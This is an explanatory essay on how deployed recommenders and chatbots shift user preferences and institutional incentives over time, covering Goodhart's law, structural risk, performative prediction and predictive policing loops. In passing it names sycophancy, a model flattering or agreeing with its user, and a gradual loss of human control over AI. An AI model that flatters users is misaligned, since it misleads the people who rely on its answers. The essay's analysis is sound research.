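# How deployed AI systems change institutional incentives and human preferences over time

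## Objectives, preferences and institutions: the basic ideas

A deployed AI system is one that people are using, not one still in development or testing. The most common kinds rank content (news feeds, video queues, search results) or hold conversations. Over months and years, both can change what their users want and what newspapers, employers and political parties have an incentive to do. These effects can occur without anyone intending them or doing wrong, and without any fault in the software. For this reason, some researchers class them as structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the conditions and incentives under which many people and organizations make choices. Most of the ideas behind this research are older than AI and come from economics, psychology and philosophy.

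### A news feed over one year

Suppose a company adds a news feed to its phone app in January. The engineers tune the feed for clicks because the company can count millions of them within an hour but has no measure of whether a story did its reader any good. One reader, Ruth, cares about cycling and city politics and has a mild weakness for celebrity trials. She opens one in ten of the council stories she sees and one in four of the trial stories, so the feed shows her more trial stories. By April she sees a council story perhaps twice a week.

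In May the editor of the regional newspaper, who gets most of her online readers through the app, compares two reports of the same budget meeting. "Council approves budget" reached almost no one. "The question that silenced the council chamber" reached forty times as many people. The staff start writing headlines like the second one, all of them accurate, and in the summer the editor moves one of her two council reporters to the courts. Meanwhile, the company tests shorter previews, so that readers have to open a story to find out what it is about. Clicks go up, and the company keeps the layout. In December the annual report shows clicks per user up by a fifth. Ruth now scrolls past the few council stories that still reach her.

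The software did what its engineers built it to do, and nobody broke a rule. The feed's objective, the quantity they tuned it to maximize, is the number of clicks. Clicks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, in this case benefit to the reader. They are also one form of engagement, which means measured use of a product and also includes replies, watch time, messages sent and return visits.

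### How the systems learn

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, as Ruth's feed does. The term dates from 1997, when Paul Resnick and Hal Varian edited a special section of *Communications of the ACM* on programs that use other people's evaluations to help people find things of interest. A blog note from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, argues that the name has shaped the field by presenting as advice what one could also call influence over how preferences form. Calling it advice understates the stakes on social media. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out that these algorithms largely determine who hears what a person posts.

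In rough outline, a recommender that learns from behaviour records what each user opened, skipped or lingered on. A statistical model uses everyone's records to estimate how likely a given user is to open each new item, and the system puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. It then records the user's response, so its output affects its later input (a feedback loop).

In *Who does not like dinosaurs*, Schnabel (2020) calls clicks, hovering and scrolling implicit feedback, which the system collects passively. Explicit feedback, such as a star rating, takes effort from the user. Implicit feedback is plentiful, but it leaves people little control over which of their actions count as information about them.

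Real feeds usually predict several actions at once. Twitter published its formula some years ago, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains its core, which is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take a certain action on the post, such as liking it or replying to it, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Suppose, with made-up weights, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.30. A post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.45 and goes first, although the user is less likely to like it. The platform, now called X, still ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted engagements, as the documentation in xAI's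 *X algorithm* describes. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X's engineers have removed every hand-written feature from the ranking, which leaves a model that learns from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

A chatbot is a program that converses with people. It is built on a language model, which is software that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning on ratings to turn the model into a helpful assistant. People score or compare sample answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and many rounds of training adjust the chatbot towards answers with higher predicted scores. The rating is a proxy for a good answer, much as a click is a proxy for a good story.

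*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns against treating a rating as the true degree of someone's preference, because the rating also depends on the rater's mood, the wording of the question, the items offered for comparison and the time since the experience. The warning concerns recommenders, but the same reasoning applies whatever people are rating.

### Preference, belief, habit and considered value

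Saying that Ruth's tastes narrowed conflates several things. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a particular agent's comparative evaluation of two items, as when Ruth prefers the trial story to the council story. A belief concerns a matter of fact. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes preferences as mental states about what the world ought to be like and beliefs as mental states about what it is like. Preferences and beliefs interact. If Ruth comes to believe that the council no longer decides anything important, she has less reason to choose council news, even though she cares about her city as much as she did in January.

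A habit is something a person does without deliberation when a familiar situation triggers it. Ruth, for example, may automatically scroll past any item that has no photograph. Franklin and colleagues count habits as preferences because they define preference to include any automatic process that produces liking or disliking. This wide definition has some merit, since automatic reactions drive much of what people do online, but it blurs the distinction between habit and preference, which matters when asking how a feed has changed someone. If Ruth deletes the app, her habit may disappear within a week, whereas a preference for items with photographs would still affect what she chose at a newsstand.

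A considered value is what a person would stand by after reflection, with good information and no hurry. On a quiet evening, Ruth might sincerely say that people who live in a city should know what its council is doing. Philosophers use a similar notion of "ideally considered preferences", the ones a person would have after calm and thorough deliberation with all the relevant facts and no errors of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work out what these would be for an actual person. Franklin and colleagues also question the conditions, because favouring calm and full information is already a preference, and some people feel that what they truly want comes out in the more emotional parts of their lives.

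When Ruth scrolls past a council story in December, the cause may be a belief, a habit or a preference, and the click log has the same entry in each case. The feed may not have displaced an earlier, settled taste, because in January Ruth may have had no view on how much trial coverage she wanted. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes that users often know too little about what is on offer to have fully formed preferences, and that using the recommender helps to form them. Economists call this preference construction.

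The company's December figures are ambiguous for a related reason. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them, the users have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its objective.

### Revealed and stated preference

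A stated preference is what people report when asked, and a revealed preference is what economists infer from their choices. When Ruth signed up for the app, she ticked "local politics" and left "celebrities" blank, but within weeks the app was ranking the trials first because of what she clicked. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives everyday examples of the same mismatch: people say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger, or say they want independent bookshops in town but buy their books online until the shops close.

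The idea of revealed preference goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from a set of options that also contains Y. This definition is attractive because people can state a preference without having to act on it, they misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can sway their answer.

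But the definition depends on the set of options, and in a news feed the recommender picks the set. If no council story appears on Ruth's screen on Tuesday, her clicks that day are no evidence about whether she likes them. Even when a person can see all the options, her choice can depend on which others are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were an orange beside it, even though she likes apples equally in both cases.

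A person's choices reflect both what she wants and how well she pursues it. Ruth may click on a trial story because she prefers trials, but she could also prefer council news and be choosing badly at the end of a long shift. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation alone cannot separate the two, so learning a person's preferences from her behaviour requires normative assumptions about how rational she is.

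*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) applies this to feeds. It contrasts revealed preferences with the choices people would make if they had adequate information, more options and enough self-control, and notes that these conditions often aren't met. Many users deplore the anger of online debate but still engage with posts that provoke it. They may underestimate the cumulative harm, see no alternative, or act on impulse.

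Stated preferences are not always the better guide, though. Ruth may have ticked "local politics" because she felt she ought to. But these difficulties do undermine the usual defence of recommenders, that they estimate people's preferences and so give people what is good for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that this defence needs an account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that research on recommenders has no coherent one. Their criticism of the defence seems right. A feed could still do its readers good, but a rising click count would not show that it does.

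### Institutions and incentives

An institution is an organisation or lasting set of rules that coordinates people, such as a newspaper, a scientific journal, an employer, a party or a court. Many philosophers hold that institutions, unlike people, have no preferences in the sense of states of mind. They do have incentives, which are rewards or penalties that make one course of action better for the institution than another. In the newspaper example, the editor may have the same views as in January about which stories matter, and may dislike the new headlines. The company never asked her for anything, but the newspaper's incentives changed because the number of readers each kind of headline brings in changed, and with it the advertising money that pays her staff.

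The effects on readers and institutions also interact. With one council reporter instead of two, the paper has fewer council stories to offer Ruth or anyone else, whatever their preferences.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law, a saying from the 1970s, describes what happens when people use a proxy as a target. In that decade central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country picked the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia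 identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to mention the law.

In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called his law a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

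*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the idea more exact. It defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and it describes four ways this can happen, all of which could occur in Ruth's year.

The "regressional" kind is a matter of arithmetic. Write the proxy as the goal plus noise:

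M = G + noise

Selecting the stories with the most clicks (M) means selecting partly for benefit to readers (G) and partly for whatever else makes people click. If the two parts are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a story two points above average in clicks will on average be only one point above average in benefit. Every imperfect proxy has this defect, but it is mild. The selected stories are still better than average, though by less than their lead in clicks.

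The "extremal" kind can do more damage. The company's early data came from readers with mixed feeds, and a link between clicks and benefit that held for them may not hold for someone whose feed is mostly trials. In the "causal" kind, the party that relies on the measure disturbs it by its own action. The company did this when it shortened its previews, which led people to click just to find out what a story was about. The "adversarial" kind involves somebody else with different goals, here the editor. She writes accurate headlines and is trying to keep her staff in work, but the headlines' effect on the click as a measure does not depend on her motives.

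The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion by studying government programmes. He set it out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noticing the problem before Goodhart, who came to it independently. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's remark roughly covers the pressure on the indicator, while Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity being measured.

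The text, reprinted as Campbell (2011), illustrates both halves with American police departments that officials judged by the share of crimes solved. Some departments distorted the statistic by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Others distorted justice itself by getting burglars to confess to old unsolved burglaries in return for lighter sentences. A burglar caught in the act did better the more crimes he admitted to, and one researcher believed that some of these confessions were false. Changing the indicator did not necessarily help. When employment offices rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff rushed interviews, and when offices counted job placements instead, staff concentrated on the applicants easiest to place.

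Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. His most suggestive comparison came from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had hardly any. He thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while almost nothing had depended on the census until recently.

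## Misuse, accident and structural risk

Writers have often divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means someone uses an AI system for a wrongful purpose, such as faking a politician's voice. In an accident, the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. People who worry about misuse discuss who should have access to powerful systems and whether researchers should publish everything they find, while those who worry about accidents try to make systems more robust and easier to understand.

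Ruth's news feed fits neither group well, because nobody meant any harm and nothing malfunctioned. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that the two-way division misses a great deal and proposed adding a structural perspective. Someone who takes this perspective asks both how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect what people do with it.

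### The railways and the emergency brake

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway network of 1914 as an example of harm without misuse or malfunction. According to one prominent account of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which left little room for a state that only wanted to defend itself. The trains ran as planned, but they may have helped to start the war and to widen it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates a structural cause better than it proves that one was at work.

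Most of their AI examples concern security. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state could fear losing its weapons and escalate first in a crisis, even if it did not want war and no AI system took part in the fighting. They also mention that AI could create monopolies if it favours big companies, replace workers and erode privacy. The regional editor's headlines belong with the economic examples, since the feed changed which headlines were profitable for her to print.

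Existing conditions also affect how people build and use AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

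Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare thinking about structural risk to studying avalanches, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

### An argument against relying on misuse alone

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not set out their case as a formal argument, but for deployed systems it comes to something like this:

1. Accounts of misuse look for a wrongdoer at the last step before the harm, and the remedies they suggest act on that person.
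2. Some harms from AI arise while everyone acts lawfully and the system works as designed.
3. In such cases, a change in one actor's behaviour would leave the risk almost unchanged.
4. Therefore limits on access, refusals by the system and punishment of offenders do not reach these harms.

The conclusion nearly follows from the first two claims alone. A chatbot can refuse to write malware, but there is no wrongful request to refuse when Ruth opens her feed, and no court will punish an editor for an accurate headline. The claim about single actors is included to answer the obvious objection that the company is the real wrongdoer and that dealing with it would be enough.

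Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote only that the older perspectives "tend to" focus on the last step, and the claim is too strong without that qualifier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes measures against misuse that begin long before anyone types a request. Developers protect the model from theft, test it for dangerous abilities, restrict some uses to vetted customers, and help defenders repair weak points in vital infrastructure.

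However, all of these measures are designed for cases that involve an adversary. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally using a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. A company that tunes its own feed for clicks cannot be misusing it under this definition, even if the feed harms its readers.

### Somebody chose the metric

A more serious objection is that harms like Ruth's do have culprits. People at the company chose clicks as the objective, saw the results and carried on. One could reasonably call that negligence, or even misuse.

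In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger objects to both terms. (An "x-risk", or existential risk, threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future.) He argues that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable when the risk was obvious and nobody took it seriously enough. As he wrote in the discussion below the post, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He thinks "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the outcome. He expects something in between, in which fairly ordinary, somewhat selfish people accept a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

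Legal grades of fault help here. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, lists five:

- intent;
- oblique intent, where the side effect is known;
- recklessness, where there is a known chance of it;
- negligence, where the person should have known of the chance;
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

In January, the company with the news feed could perhaps have called its effect on local news an accident, or at worst negligence. By December, it had a year of click logs. If anyone there had noticed the effect and kept the feed's objective anyway, the company's conduct would be better described as recklessness or oblique intent.

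The objection shows that structural harms can be someone's fault. It weakens the argument above less, because that argument requires only that the conduct be lawful and the system work as designed, and some reckless choices are lawful. Legislators could change that by creating new duties for platforms, but this would change the conditions under which every platform operates, which is the kind of remedy Zwetsloot and Dafoe favour. Krueger himself thinks that most existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He objects to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

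Part of the dispute is about the meaning of the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Krueger that people often get blamed for accidents, and that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. He seems right about the word. But he also agreed that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for the most extreme AI risks, since two countries could wipe out humanity in a war between their AI systems without any accident or misuse in his sense.

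### Whether talk of structure excuses people

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, raised the opposite worry in the same discussion. He thought "accident" invites blame, as it did for Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. The worry is fair. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* that responsibility for systemic risks is spread across so many actors that the usual ways of holding people to account become inadequate. A company could easily use that as an excuse and say it was only responding to its market.

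Krueger conceded that there was a rhetorical case against the word. He replied that the alternative leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when the incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

Krueger does not put it this way, but I think a better reply would separate the question of who is to blame from the question of what would prevent the next case.

The Uber engineers chose to switch off the brake, as a commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* insists, though the commenter allows that they may have feared for their livelihoods. Uber's managers and the public can hold those engineers responsible and still expect other engineers to make the same choice under the same pressure. People also created that pressure, including the executives who decided how to judge the unit.

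### How much one actor can change

The weakest premise is that changing one actor leaves the risk almost unchanged, because this is truer in some cases than in others. It holds fairly well for the editor, since if she goes back to "Council approves budget", readers in the app will probably open another outlet's story about a trial, and the city will be no better informed. It holds less well for the company if most people in the region get their news through its app, because a decision to stop ranking by clicks would then change what nearly all of them see.

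The company might answer that its users would move to a more engaging rival, and in a crowded market it could be right. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how much competition there is and how readily users switch. Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim only that it holds "in many situations", and it may well be false for a dominant platform.

This affects what counts as structural risk. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Harm from a dominant company's feed might not meet this definition, because changing that one system might have prevented it. Ruth's year easily fits the looser description they give later in the paper, under which structural harms are ones that no human or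 AI intends and that build up slowly enough to leave time for a response.

The premise looks stronger where many AI systems interact. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), most safety research concerns the robustness or alignment of a single system, but systems that adapt to each other can produce dangerous feedback loops. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) similarly argues that individually well-aligned agents can still take part in harmful collective behaviour. Correcting one agent would then achieve little.

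### Overlapping categories

Many harms have more than one kind of cause. Suppose researchers release a language model because their careers depend on publishing, and a stranger uses it to flood the internet with false stories. The stranger misused the model, but had access to it because the researchers had an incentive to release it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* uses a similar example to argue that structure is mainly a perspective one can take on any risk, rather than a fixed set of risks. If so, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives contributed to a given harm.

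Other classifications have the same problem. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into any one category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes the comment that risks from interacting AI systems are more a catalyst of other risks than a separate risk.

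Some harms have both a malicious user and bad incentives behind them. This overlap weakens the argument's conclusion, because blocking the user does some good in those cases. The conclusion holds in full only for harms with no malicious user.

### Whether the harms are real yet

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, systems that can act on a computer as well as produce text. Tools that let an agent change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use between November 2024 and February 2026, as estimated from downloads. Yet Stein calls the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical" and says they have not yet materialised.

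His examples are bank runs set off by many agents withdrawing money at once, agents flooding emergency phone lines, and online reference works becoming less varied as agents edit them. His remark does not cover feeds, which have ranked what people read for many years. The growth he measured gives some reason to expect that the situation with agents will change.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider whether AI's effects on individual people's autonomy could add up and disrupt whole political or economic systems. They call such possibilities highly speculative and say that researchers lack methods to detect or measure them. This is partly because a structural change tends to affect everyone in a market or country, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The argument about structural risk shows that AI could cause harm that measures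 against misuse would miss, but only studies of particular systems can show how common or serious that harm is.

### Strengths of the misuse approach

Companies have good reasons to work on preventing misuse. Some of the worst harms depend on one person with bad intentions, and in those cases changing one actor's behaviour can prevent the harm. Shah and colleagues point out that laws, police and social norms already prevent most deliberate mass harm by making it difficult or unattractive. AI could weaken these protections by giving weapons expertise to people who lack it, helping them avoid detection, and letting them act without accomplices who might refuse or talk.

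The approach also gives developers a definite procedure. They describe how a certain kind of attacker could cause severe harm, decide what level of model ability would help that attacker significantly, and write test tasks as proxies for that ability. If the model fails the tasks, the developers can argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. If it passes, they add safeguards and ask a "red team" to try to defeat them, often with advantages a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. This procedure produces a documented argument that others can check.

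There is no similarly clear-cut test for structural effects. A red team has no obvious way to find out, for example, whether a feed will cause a newspaper to move a reporter from covering the council to covering the courts. A company that looks mainly for adversaries can also overlook how its product affects ordinary users. OpenAI has acknowledged that the safety checks able to block a release focused mostly on malicious users.

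### Structural risk in current frameworks

Shah, Dafoe and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the risks into misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend), mistakes and structural risks. Their examples of structural risks include AI companions that distract people from genuine relationships, a population that relies on the same assistant for moral decisions, and a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political and economic tasks. They leave structural risks out of scope because each may need its own solution, and the solutions often require new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create alone.

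That is a reasonable division of labour for a technical paper about severe harm, provided that others study what it leaves out. Shah and colleagues still cover part of the subject, because they classify sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, as misalignment. Sycophancy could equally be classified as a structural risk if competition for users rewards it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced with help from more than 100 experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, and they discuss two: effects on jobs and on human autonomy. These take up about 12 pages, compared with 26 for malicious use and 13 for malfunctions. In a separate chapter, they describe competitive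 pressure on developers, the kind of cause at work in the Uber case, as an obstacle to managing risk. Because the report focuses on general-purpose AI, it largely leaves out specialised feed rankers like Ruth's.

The EU uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense. Companies can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to meet some of their obligations under the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, considering examples in the code such as risks to public mental health, risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power.

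As written, the code could cover more structural harms than Google DeepMind's approach does. But it counts a risk as systemic only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and many effects of feeds and chatbots do not depend on such capabilities. The code's description of harmful manipulation, "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", is also a poor fit for a system that changes people as a by-product of maximising clicks. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations.

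Ruth's feed would more naturally come under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) examines that law together with the AI Act and lists feedback loops on large platforms among the ways AI can create systemic risk.

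## Feedback loops between a system and the people it measures

Ruth's feed was in a feedback loop from its first week, because each day's ranking affected the clicks that shaped the next day's ranking. But the feed could have filled up with trial stories in more than one way, and anyone who wants to fix it needs to know which one happened.

Reading about trials may have given Ruth more of a taste for them. In that case the loop changed Ruth herself, and the click log accurately reflects her new tastes. Or her tastes may have stayed the same, and the feed showed her so few council stories that it stopped collecting evidence about her interest in them. That loop affects only the records, and the company could break it by occasionally showing her a random selection of stories. Loops can also form through training text. If the newspaper's staff draft headlines with a chatbot, and a developer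 later trains a new model on the newspaper's archive, the new model learns partly from the old one's output.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives these loops a general mathematical form and calls a prediction performative when it influences the predicted outcome. If a bank expects an applicant to default, for example, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

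Textbook machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's expected loss on the data it gives rise to is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Z is a data point, such as a loan applicant's details and whether she repaid, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the people, so the usual methods for finding the best model no longer apply directly.

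A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces once deployed, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A company with a stable model can stop retraining, but another model might still do better on the different data it would produce.

Companies rarely know how people will respond to a model they have not tried. They deploy one, collect the new data, retrain and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to a single stable model if

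ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift for a given change in the model, β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. After each round of retraining, any two starting models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is below one, repeated retraining shrinks the gap towards zero.

Retraining a model may never settle on stable predictions if those predictions affect outcomes strongly enough. In one toy case, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining switches the prediction between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app could behave like this if it sent every driver away from the road it expected to be busy.

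### Why steering can beat accurate prediction

Suppose a video service predicts how many hours a user will watch next week and uses the prediction, θ, to decide how much to queue up. In response, users watch 1 + 0.5θ hours on average. The variance is 4 − 0.5θ, which falls as θ rises because people who follow a long queue behave more alike. The penalty for a wrong prediction is the squared error.

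With squared error, the best prediction for a set of data is its average. The service starts at θ = 0, observes an average of 1 hour and retrains to θ = 1. Users then average 1.5 hours, so the next retraining gives 1.5 and the one after gives 1.75, with the distance to 2 halving each time. At θ = 2, users watch exactly 2 hours on average, so the model is stable.

The expected loss is the variance plus the square of the gap between the average and the prediction:

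PR(θ) = (4 − 0.5θ) + (1 − 0.5θ)²

| Prediction θ | Average outcome | Variance | Squared gap | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 (stable) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 (optimal) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |

At θ = 3 the service overestimates by half an hour, which adds 0.25 to its mean squared error, but the variance is 0.5 lower than at the stable point. Better forecasting can only close the gap between the prediction and the average, while steering can also make people less varied and so more predictable.

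Plain retraining would not find this solution, because from θ = 3 it would move to 2.5, then 2.25, and back towards 2. But if the engineers tried several values of θ on different groups of users and kept the one with the lowest error, they would end up near 3, perhaps without noticing that they had made their users more predictable. The objective contains an influence incentive, which means that every best strategy changes the person whose responses the system scores.

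Perdomo and colleagues make a similar point with a biased coin whose chance of heads shifts towards the prediction. In one made-up example, the stable model predicts 75 per cent heads and is right. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent, which pushes the true figure up to 77 per cent. Its loss is slightly lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. They also proved, under some further conditions, that the stable and optimal models lie within a distance proportional to ε, which measures how strongly people respond to predictions, so steering can reduce the loss only slightly when people barely respond.

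A predictor's accuracy would not reveal whether it is steering the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. A bank's forecasts of default could pass every such test even if its interest rates had caused many of the defaults.

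### Patrols and the records they produce

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes enter the records used to make the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Crime rates never change in the model, so the feedback comes entirely from the records.

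One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each day the system draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls, and the officer goes to A if it is red and to B if it is black. The system then puts the ball back and, if the officer finds a crime, adds another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls is the system's estimate of A's share of crime, and ideally it would settle at the true share.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, each area's true share is half. But the mix of colours in the urn settles at a random value that depends on the starting contents and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely.

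Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. While the urn holds equal numbers, about 10 of every 21 new balls are red, which matches A's share of the crime. But these additions leave more balls for B than for A, so the officer visits B more often and finds a still larger share of the crime there. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the visits, although it has only 52 per cent of the crime.

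Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby, and these reports reduce the error without removing it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A about 46 per cent of visits when it should have 48. That error is small, and the runaway result depends heavily on how much of the data the officers generate themselves. But the distortion grows as crime rates diverge, which is when a forecast is most useful.

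The remedy is to discard some records. If the officer spends 90 per cent of days in area A and 10 per cent in area B, the police drop 90 per cent of the crimes found in A and 10 per cent of those found in B. The remaining records are then split between the areas as they would be if the officer had visited both equally often.

Ensign and colleagues tested this on drug crime data from Oakland, California. Estimated crime rates justified sending 57 per cent of officers to the area with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the area with the second most. When the urn model used only discovered crimes, it sent every officer to the first area. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, whose allocations varied greatly from run to run. Once they filtered the records, the allocations fluctuated around the right share.

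### What later studies of policing found

The best field data come from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 target boxes, drawn up by either a forecasting algorithm or a human analyst. The source was picked at random, and the officers did not know which it was. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes, but those boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, a predictive policing company.

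The trial provides little evidence about feedback loops, though. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine where police end up after long use of the algorithm. The trial also targeted burglary and car crime, which the public mostly reports, and the urn model implies a weaker loop for such crimes. The two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions, so any slow distortion of the records would have affected both.

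Victims' crime reports have their own bias. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation based on Bogotá in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate. The simulation included no patrols, so police deployment could not have contributed to this result, and skewed records can therefore do harm without a feedback loop.

Semsar and colleagues used a 300-day simulation of Baltimore to compare predictive policing with the older practice of sending officers to past hot spots. Both produced feedback loops. The predictive system was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster, and in some cases it sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods. These results alone therefore don't justify returning to the older method.

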